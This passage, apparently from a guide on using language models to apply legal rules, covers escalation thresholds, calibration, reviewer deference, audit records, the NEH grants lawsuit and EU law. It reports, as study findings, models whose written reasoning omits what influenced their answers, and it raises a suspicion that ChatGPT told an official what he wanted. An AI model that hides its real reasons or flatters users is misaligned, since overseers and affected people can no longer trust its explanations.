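The method did even worse at choosing cases for review. By Scher's account, at least one judge found the text ambiguous in five cases, and the method flagged only one of those. It also flagged two of the three cases in which no judge found ambiguity. In a dispute over the powers of the Secretary of Homeland Security, the judges were divided, but none of the model's 100 scores fell below 99.79. When the average score was in the middle, the model had usually given confident answers in both directions, depending on the paraphrase.

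Scher tested only eight cases on a model that is now long out of date, and asked it to answer the legal question, not to judge whether the text was ambiguous. A newer model that can answer "unclear" may do much better. Still, the study shows that an average of 43 may reflect only the model's sensitivity to wording rather than doubt about the law.

Disagreement between repeated runs is a second possible sign that a case should go to a person. Scher, following Jonathan Choi, objects that this variation comes from the temperature setting and not from real uncertainty. The objection holds for low temperatures. But if the company keeps the temperature at 1 and the model answers in one word, the share of yes answers estimates the model's probability of saying yes, though not the probability that yes is right.

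The company can also compare different models to help catch mistakes that only one of them makes. This works only if the models usually agree on clear cases. Scher reports that when Choi asked eight models the same questions about ordinary meaning, their agreement score was 0.051, close to zero, compared with 0.285 for 1,007 people. If its models disagreed that often, the company would have to send nearly every case to review.

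Another option is a separate check for gaps between the facts and the rule before anyone gives a verdict. *Identifying Semantic Gaps between Legal Case Descriptions and Logical Fact Formulas* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh, workshop paper, July 2026) sorts such gaps into four types. Its example is a rule that drivers turning left from a main road into a side road must signal. In the case, a farmer on a tractor signals and turns right from a road 7.6 metres wide, outside a built-up area.

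| Gap | Definition | In the example | What the telephone company would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Condition false on every reasonable reading | He turns right, not left | Answer "no" |
| Unmentioned | No reasonable reading makes it true or false | Nothing about a side road | Call back and ask |
| Open-textured | True on some reasonable readings, false on others | Is this a "main road"? | Refer to a person |
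| Specified | The facts are more specific than the rule | The vehicle is a tractor | Note it for later cases |

The definitions leave out cases where the condition is true on one reading and undecided on another. For example, a caller might say that the customer will attack his brother "when he gets back", which could mean Friday (true) or some unknown date (undecided). No reading makes the condition false, so the gap is neither unmentioned nor open-textured. The company would probably treat it as a missing fact and call back.

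Fungwacharakorn and colleagues gave four models these definitions and six cases from German traffic law. The following counts come from the precision and recall they report:

| Model | Open-textured gaps found, of 4 | False alarms | Unmentioned gaps found, of 3 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash-Lite | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

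All four models found the single contradicted gap and most of the specified ones. Three of them missed two of the four open-textured gaps, the kind the telephone company most needs to find. But with only four such gaps, the true detection rate for those models could be anywhere from 7% to 93%, and no legal expert had checked the answer key. Builders can already use these types of gap, but there is still very little evidence that models can detect them.

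The company can compare all these signals on the 100 calls its panel has judged. These are invented results:

| Signal | Borderline calls flagged, of 24 | Clear calls flagged, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "unclear" | 3 | 2 |
| Twenty runs are not unanimous | 11 | 6 |
| Two models disagree | 10 | 9 |
| Separate check finds an open-textured gap | 13 | 8 |
| Any of the four | 19 | 18 |

Referring a call whenever any signal appears catches 19 of the 24 borderline calls, but about half of the calls referred are clear. Whether that is too many depends on what a review costs and what it prevents.

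### Setting the threshold

Suppose a review costs the company $10 and a wrong disclosure costs it $200 on average. If a "yes" has a probability $p$ of being wrong, acting on it has an expected cost of $200p$ dollars. A review is worth its cost when

$$200p > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 5\%$$

In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong 2% of the time and an error costs $200, a $10 review effectively costs $14 ($10 plus 2% of $200), and the threshold rises from 5% to 7%.

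A wrong "no" needs a separate threshold because it can lead to a death. If the company values that error at $1 million, it should review any "no" with more than a 0.001% chance of being wrong. It could not realistically measure a rate that small, because it would need about 300,000 calls without an error to be reasonably sure of it. A more practical policy is to send a person every "no" that any of the signals casts doubt on, which will include few requests from the marketing department.

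The calculation also needs calibrated probabilities. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, among the verdicts it rates as 90% likely to be right, about 90% are right. Vote shares don't have this property automatically, because a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20. The company can find out what its vote shares are worth by looking at past verdicts on clear calls. Suppose it has 300 cases in which the model said yes:

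| Runs that said yes, of 20 | Verdicts | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 17 to 19 | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| 11 to 16 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Only the unanimous verdicts have an error rate below the 5% threshold. If the company reviews the other 100, it pays $1,000 for reviews and $800 for the four errors that remain, or $1,800 in total. Reviewing everything would cost $3,000, and reviewing nothing would cost $4,200. These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

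This calculation doesn't apply to truly borderline cases, where neither verdict is an error. The company refers these because it wants a named person to make the choice and answer for it.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

Four errors in 200 could be luck, and the true error rate might be above 5%. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that allows for this. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and a tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, $\delta$. The method then finds a confidence cutoff $\lambda$ for which

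$$P(\text{verdict matches the human majority} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The model abstains whenever its confidence is below the cutoff.

The method finds the cutoff using a calibration set, a sample of cases that people have already judged. It starts with the strictest cutoff and computes an upper bound on the rate of disagreement, which is higher than the observed rate because the sample is small. It then lowers the cutoff step by step, as long as the bound stays at or below $\alpha$.

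With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 10%, the telephone company would start with the 200 unanimous verdicts. These include four errors, which gives an upper bound of about 4% on the error rate, so they pass. Adding the next 60 verdicts brings the total to nine errors in 260, or 3.5%, but the upper bound rises to about 5.4%. This is above the 5% limit, so the method stops and the model decides only the unanimous cases.

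The measure of confidence only has to be generally higher when the model is more likely to agree with people. It doesn't have to be calibrated, so vote shares will do. With a poor measure, the guarantee still holds, but the model abstains more often. To get a better measure, Jung and colleagues had the model imitate several people. They prompted it up to five times, each time with a few examples of judgments, taken where possible from a different person. They then averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo, this roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

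The paper tested its method on choosing the better of two texts. A cheap model judged each pair first and passed the pair to a stronger model when its confidence was too low. "Escalate" in the title means asking another model, so the telephone company would have to add a person at the end of the chain.

| Task | Target agreement | Share of cases judged | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
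| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The models left more than a third of the cases undecided in both tests. Trusting GPT-4 Turbo's own probabilities instead covered 89.6% of the summaries but met the target in only 42% of trials. It almost never met the target on chatbot answers. All these models are old, and current ones would probably cover more cases, but the method for setting the cutoff doesn't depend on the model.

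The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases come from the same population as the cases the model will judge. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, a mild violation of this assumption, and the method still met its targets. A new kind of threat, or callers who have learned what persuades the model, could violate it more seriously. The company would need new calibration calls whenever it changes the model, the question or the definition.

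The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts. With more data, the method might accept the company's 17-to-19 group because the many unanimous verdicts keep that average low. One in 12 verdicts in the group would still be wrong, and at the company's costs the whole group would be worth reviewing. The average can also hide a high error rate for a small group of callers.

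A model's agreement with the majority means little when the majority is narrow, but its abstentions can help somewhat to identify such cases. On average, 81.5% of people chose the majority answer in cases where the models abstained, compared with 90.2% in cases the models judged. The models therefore tended to abstain on more disputed cases, though most people agreed even on those.

### Declining when translations disagree

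Amazon's cloud business sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy and approves only those it can prove. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives detailed counts. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion, and a solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. If they don't, the service by default reports the translation as ambiguous.

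If they do, the solver tests the conclusion against the policy. As when the rules are run both ways, it may find that the conclusion could be true or false. In one example, a pensioner asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The solver finds one scenario in which she can't get in and another in which she buys discounted credit and pays just under $35.34. The service doesn't approve the chatbot's reply because the correct answer depends on a detail missing from the question.

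An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers, three times each, using policies that no expert had corrected.

| Version | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Valid answers not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 814 |
| Two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 940 |
| All three must agree | 169 | 10 | 962 |

The strictest version approved 179 of the 1,689 exchanges. The other 1,510 (89%) included answers it correctly judged to be wrong, but also 85% of the valid ones. The paper reports a "soundness" (the share of all exchanges that did not receive a wrong approval) above 99%. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining. About one in 18 approvals was wrong, which would matter more to a customer relying on an approval.

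Requiring all three translations to agree can still be worthwhile. It removed a net 165 approvals, of which 17, or about 10%, were wrong. At the telephone company's costs, sending those 165 to a person would be worth the expense, because more than 5% were wrong. Correcting the policy helped more. Several hours of expert work on an airline's refund policy raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none, though on only 62 test items. Nearly all the researchers work for the company that sells the service.

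In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett look for mistranslations by translating a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again. If the two logical versions aren't equivalent, the researchers try to find and repair the step that went wrong.

Both methods are better at catching mistranslation than vagueness. If three models all tend to read any threat with a date as imminent, they will all translate Tuesday's call as imminentThreat(X), and the solver will detect no disagreement. The telephone company can use repeated translation to check its rules, but it still needs the panel to identify which calls people would dispute.

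### When the reviewer follows the model

Referral achieves little if the reviewer just approves what the model suggested. Scher warns judges of this and cites research on aircraft automation. In one study, almost all the students switched off an autopilot that was failing, but almost half of the trained pilots left it on. People can also miss a problem because the system didn't report one, which Scher considers the more likely mistake with language models.

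The simplest precaution is blind review, in which the reviewer reads the transcript and the definition and records an answer before seeing the model's verdict. The company can reveal the verdict afterwards, in case it helps the reviewer catch something he missed, and keep both of his answers if he changes his mind. It should also mix some clear calls into the queue, because a reviewer who knows that every call is doubtful may start to see calls as more doubtful than they are.

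The company can measure how much its reviewers defer to the model. Suppose it takes 100 referred calls and shows reviewers the model's verdict on a random half. Reviewers agree with the model on 45 of those 50 calls, but on only 34 of the 50 they review blind. The difference is 22 percentage points, give or take 15, so seeing the verdict almost certainly affects their decisions. It might improve them. To find out, the company can add past calls on which the panel was nearly unanimous and the model was wrong, and count how often reviewers accept the wrong verdict.

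Reviewers can't correct calls they never see. When the model is confidently wrong, the case may show none of the signals that would send it to a person, and the company can't learn from referred cases how often this happens. It therefore has to audit a random sample of the calls it did not refer, again without showing the auditor the verdict. If it audits 50 a month, or 600 a year, and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.5%. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 600 will contain no errors 55% of the time.

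The company can improve its chances of finding errors by also reading every unreferred call that mentions someone getting hurt. Suppose there are 100 such calls in one month, with two errors among them, and auditors find no errors in 50 of the other 855. Dividing two errors by 150 audited calls would give 1.3%, which is far too high because the auditors looked where errors were likely. A better estimate is two in 955, or about 0.2%. If the auditors read the calls about violence on the day they come in, they may also find a wrong "no" on Tuesday, while the police still have until Friday to act.

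## Keeping records that let others check and contest the verdict

An auditor can reread the transcript of Tuesday's call and judge the threat for himself. To find out why the agent sent the address, he also needs the question the model answered, the facts it received and every answer it gave. The customer's lawyer may want the same records a year later, when the supplier has withdrawn the model and nobody remembers the call. If the company didn't save them on the day of the call, it probably won't be able to reconstruct them. A lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants in the United States shows how important such records can be.

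### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public education. In early April 2025 DOGE, the group behind the Veterans Affairs tool, cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly societies and grant holders sued, and a federal court in Manhattan ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes how two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose which grants to cancel.

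New executive orders had required agencies to end spending on "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and certain other causes. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on how much it promoted these causes. Fox then went through the grants rated not applicable, which numbered 1,162 according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

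One grant was for restoring a house in Albany, New York, from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT linked it to DEI, saying the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of that period. Another grant was for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT linked this to DEI too, but its explanation only summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI".

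Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a list of 1,057 grants marked as DEI. In all, about 1,477 grants went onto lists for cancellation, and DOGE spared about 40. McMahon doesn't say how many times ChatGPT answered yes, but the plaintiffs say about 400 grants were flagged by neither the staff nor ChatGPT. If these lists all cover the same grants, ChatGPT answered yes for roughly 700 to 760 of the 1,162 grants in which the staff had found nothing to flag, or at least six in ten. Part of the difference between the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers must come from the question ChatGPT was given, because a project can "relate at all" to something without promoting it.

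### What the ruling decided

The government argued that there was no real constitutional problem because any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and Fox had copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into his lists. The government could not name one grant Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared the argument to a lawyer blaming the software for invented case citations in a brief.

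She ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated freedom of speech because DOGE chose which grants to cancel based on the views it saw in them and their association with the previous administration. They violated equal protection because DOGE used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to select the grants. DOGE also had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants.

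The government would have lost on these grounds even if ChatGPT had labeled every grant correctly. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether a label was correct, since a grant was marked for cancellation once it had the label. She did not rule that officials may never classify with a language model, or that they must define their terms. The plaintiffs also claimed that the mass cancellation was arbitrary, and the lack of a definition would have mattered more directly to that claim. She left it undecided because the plaintiffs had already won and it was unsettled whether her court could hear the claim.

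The ruling implies that an organisation that delegates classification to a model must answer for the verdicts it adopts as its own. It applies to the US government under the Constitution and doesn't bind a telephone company. But the reasoning rests on who chose the tool, wrote the question and acted on the answers, and the telephone company does all three. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so a higher court could narrow or reverse it if the government appealed. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear whether the government would do so.

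### What to record for each verdict

The government first gave the plaintiffs 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them mentioned the selection criteria, DOGE's role or ChatGPT. It handed over about 3,700 more only after the court ordered it to. The earlier letters to grant holders hadn't helped either, because they all used the same wording about the agency's "needs and priorities" and the president's agenda.

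Even the fuller record leaves it unclear whether the quoted prompt produced the quoted answers. The American Council of Learned Societies quotes a final sentence of Fox's prompt, omitted from the court's opinion, that told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet answers in the opinion contain both phrases. The answer about plastics also runs to more than 170 characters, despite the limit of 120, and the prompt never asked for a tag. ChatGPT may have ignored its instructions, or Fox may have used more than one version of the prompt. A log of each prompt with its answer would settle the question.

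The case suggests what a builder should store for each verdict, and why:

| What to store | What a reader can check with it | In the grants case |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | Whether the question matches the rule | The order was to end DEI programmes and grants; Fox asked what relates "at all" to DEI |
| Facts shown to the model | Whether something important was missing | Short descriptions, not applications |
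| Full prompt | Whether the wording was slanted or vague | Two accounts of the prompt differ |
| Model version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same system | The opinion names only "ChatGPT" |
| Every run | Whether the model was divided | The opinion mentions no repeated runs |
| Stated reason | What the organisation relied on | Fox copied it into his lists |
| Whether the predicate was pivotal | Whether a different verdict would have helped | Often it would not have |
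| Who reviewed it | Whether a person made an independent judgment | The NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons |

The entry on pivotal predicates needs some arithmetic. A grant with the DEI label could not be kept. But DOGE also cancelled about 420 grants without the label (1,477 minus 1,057), treating them as suspect because the previous administration had awarded them. It spared about 40 unlabelled grants, or roughly one in eleven. Even if the historian of plastics had proved that his project had nothing to do with DEI, he would probably still have lost the money. ChatGPT's verdict more often determined the reason DOGE recorded than whether the grant was cancelled.

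A record of who reviewed the verdict should also state what that person could change. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, knew enough to object to some verdicts but had no power to overturn them. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reasons plainly showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused and then sent the cancellation letters under his name.

For Tuesday's call, the telephone company's record could look like this, with invented details:

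```
Request         2214, Tuesday 14:05: send customer's address to police
Predicate       imminentThreat(X)
Rule text       r2: imminentThreat(X) ⇒ [O] disclose(X)
                r2 > r1, r1 > r3 (rule set 4)
Facts shown     Full transcript of the call, stored unedited
Facts withheld  Shift supervisor's write-up
Prompt          Wording 3 (court-order definition), stored in full
Model           ExampleModel 3.1, build of 2 February; temperature 1
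Runs            20: 14 yes, 6 no; every answer stored
Verdict         Yes, by majority
Stated reason   "He plans to act on Friday, which leaves little time."
Other facts     personalData: yes; operatorRequest: yes
Pivotal         Yes. With a "no", the agent must not disclose
Referred        Yes, because the runs were not unanimous
Reviewer        J. Ortiz, not involved in the request
                Answer before seeing the verdict: yes, 14:40
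Outcome         Address sent to police, 14:42
```

Twenty runs produce 20 explanations, and the company has to choose one to print as the reason. It should set a method in advance, such as taking the first run that agrees with the majority, or somebody will choose the most persuasive one. The six explanations for "no" are also worth keeping because they are the closest thing the customer has to an argument for his side.

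The system should write the record when it makes the decision, and later corrections should be added without changing the original entry. Fox and Cavanaugh also used the messaging app Signal, which automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon declined to penalise the government for the lost messages, partly because the plaintiffs had won without them. A customer who lost such records and had no spreadsheets or testimony to rely on would be worse off.

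### Testing the stated reason

A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what made it answer as it did, but it can also be the justification that an organisation adopts. Fox's lists were strong evidence of that justification, because he copied the reasons into them and defended several under oath.

Fox's prompt shows one cause of the weakness. It required ChatGPT to write "yes" or "no" first and explain afterwards. A language model produces text in order, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. Asking for the reason first removes this problem, but the model may still write a reason that fits an answer it was already likely to give.

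*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that models that write out their reasoning before they answer often leave out what influenced them. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the method still works on any model because it compares the written reasoning with an influence known to have changed the answer.

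The same comparison would help explain ChatGPT's answers about two veterans' projects in the grants case. It answered yes for a series of discussions on Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature, because that programme "focuses on veterans". Both projects focused on veterans, so that reason can't explain the different answers. McMahon concluded that the difference was the veterans' ethnicity. This is likely, but the projects also differed in other ways, and reading clubs may sound less like DEI than public recognition does. Deleting the word "Chinese" from the first description, changing nothing else, and asking again 20 times would test McMahon's explanation.

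The telephone company can test its own records in this way. The stated reason for Tuesday's verdict cites the date, so the company changes the date and leaves the rest of the transcript alone. It also changes something that the reason does not mention. Suppose the transcript notes that the caller is crying, and the company gets these invented results:

| Change to the transcript | Runs that say yes, of 20 |
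|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| The brother comes home in three months, not on Friday | 12 |
| No mention of crying | 5 |

The model cited the date, which barely affected the verdict, but never mentioned the crying, which had a large effect. The verdict in the second row is also wrong, because the threat would clearly not be imminent under the company's definition if the brother were three months away.

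With so few runs, the company has to allow for chance. If the share of yes answers is $p_1$ before the change and $p_2$ after it, with $n$ runs each, the effect of the change is approximately

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the crying, this gives a difference of 45 percentage points, plus or minus 28, so the true difference is very unlikely to be zero. For the date, it gives 10 points, plus or minus 29, so the date could still matter a good deal. With 200 runs each and the same shares, both margins would shrink to about nine points.

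A stated reason can be accurate even if removing the cited fact leaves the verdict unchanged. If a man is outside a woman's door with a knife and shouts that he will kill her tonight, either fact may be enough for a yes. A model that cites the knife would then give the same verdict without it, so the company should also test removing both facts together. Almost any competent reader would change the verdict if the date moved by three months, so a changed verdict shows that the date affects the model's decision, but not that it was the most important factor. The test is most informative over many cases. If changing the cited fact leaves the verdict the same in 15 of the 40 doubtful threats, the company should not offer customers the stated reasons as explanations.

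McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests which answer Fox wanted, and gave it. She had no experimental evidence for this, but it is easy to test. For each project, someone can ask the original question, then ask whether the project has "nothing to do with DEI", and count how often the model agrees with both.

### When the model version changes

These tests must be run on the model that gave the verdict, so the company should test the stated reason soon after any verdict that was both pivotal and doubtful, and store the results with the record.

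Before it switches to a new version, it should run the same prompt and settings on a stored test set, such as the panel's 100 calls, and compare the answers with the old version's call by call. It should not change the wording of the question at the same time, because it would then be unable to tell which change had altered a verdict. These are invented results for a new version:

| What the panel accepts | Calls | Old version | New version |
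|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all accept only yes | 10 | 9 right | 7 right |
| Nearly all accept only no | 66 | 62 right | 65 right |
| Members disagree | 15 | 11 yes | 4 yes |

The new version has slightly higher overall accuracy on the clear calls (72 of 76 right, against 71 for the old one), but it misses three of the ten clear threats, where the old one missed one. It also finds a threat much less often in cases where people disagree. That may be an improvement, but if the company switches without looking at the last row, it will change its policy on disputed threats without deciding to.

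Ten clear threats are too few for a reliable check. A version that misses one clear threat in ten would get all ten right 35% of the time, but all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. The company should add clear threats to the set, even though they are rare in practice. It should also decide beforehand which results would rule a version out, because people will be tempted to explain away a cheaper model's failures.

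Simpson and colleagues got different results a month apart under the same model name, so the company should rerun the test set on a schedule as well as after announced changes. It should also add new calls occasionally, since old ones may end up in a supplier's training data or stop resembling what callers report.

### What European law requires

If the telephone company had customers in the European Union, they would have specific rights to challenge the agent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can contest the result, give their own view and demand that a human step in.

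An organisation can't necessarily avoid this by letting a program produce a score and leaving the decision to somebody else. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on such an arrangement in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the figure to lenders. When a person who had been refused a loan asked for details, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, since the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it.

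In the grants case, DOGE acted on the tool's verdicts and blamed the tool. SCHUFA, by contrast, made the scores and argued that the lenders who used them were responsible. Neither court accepted an argument that would have left the affected people with no one to hold responsible.

When the telephone company's agent sends an address without review, the decision is automated regardless of *SCHUFA*. *SCHUFA* becomes relevant if the company buys its verdicts from a supplier. It may also extend to cases where the company's own reviewer has the last word, though the Court was not asked about that. The Court's test for drawing strongly on a score concerns how much weight the decision-maker gives it in practice, and the Court set no percentage. This is different from whether the predicate is pivotal. A reviewer who is free to disagree with the model but almost never does is drawing strongly on it.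 The company's comparison of blind reviews with ones where the reviewer saw the verdict would be useful evidence of how much weight reviewers give the verdict.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit too poor. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the customer must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that explaining to what extent different data would have changed the result could be enough.

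The flip test and the changed-fact test provide this kind of explanation. The telephone company could tell Tuesday's customer that it sent his address because a model and then a member of staff judged a reported threat to be imminent, and that it would otherwise have withheld the address. It should be more careful about repeating the model's stated reason. If the date hardly affected the verdict, an explanation that cites the date doesn't describe the procedure actually applied.

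Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses certain high-risk systems. A person can ask what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, if it significantly affects him in a way that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating and classifying emergency calls. It is debatable whether this covers the telephone company. The woman on Tuesday did not call an emergency service, but the agent did sort her call for the police.

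When Article 86 takes effect is also open to argument. The Act's duties for the listed high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a customer could argue that the delay doesn't affect it. A company could reply that Article 86 depends on the postponed rules about which systems count as high-risk, and so has no practical effect until December 2027. The company is safer if it can already answer requests for an explanation, particularly as the GDPR has no such delay.

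### Who may see the record

A complete record is useful to the customer, but it could endanger the caller. The customer has sworn to kill his brother, and the transcript might show him who reported the threat. Removing the caller's name may not protect her, because she may be the only person who knew about both the threat and Friday. Telling the customer before Friday that the police have his address could also put his brother at risk. The company therefore has good reason to delay its notice and to withhold the transcript from him, but not to withhold it from everyone.

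*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a way to handle this. A company that relies on trade secrets or on other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The telephone company could divide access along these lines:

| Reader | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Public | Rules, priorities, definition, examples, error rates |
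| Customer | The verdict, whether it was pivotal, how many runs agreed, who to complain to |
| Internal auditor | The full record, without the verdict at first |
| Authority or court | The full record and the means to rerun it |

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy here than for a credit agency. The company owns the question and the answers, and it can name the model's version without revealing how the supplier built it. It can cover the rest in its contract with the supplier, including notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version.

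Gaming is a more serious risk, because someone who knows the definition, the examples and the model can test hundreds of invented stories in private and phone in one that gets a yes every time. Keeping the definition secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent customers from challenging a bad definition, and it wouldn't stop a caller with a grudge from guessing that the threat should sound urgent. It is better for the company to publish the definition and keep secret the questions staff use to verify a story. If a caller can get an address with a few well-chosen words, the problem is that the company is acting on unverified calls.

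The longer the company keeps records, the greater the risk that somebody steals them, and losing a store of every reported threat, with names and addresses, would be serious. The company can soon delete the full text of routine requests from the marketing department and keep only the counts. It should keep the full records of disclosures, and of calls about violence in which the agent disclosed nothing, until the time for complaints has passed. If the brother dies on Friday, his family will ask why the agent didn't disclose the threat.
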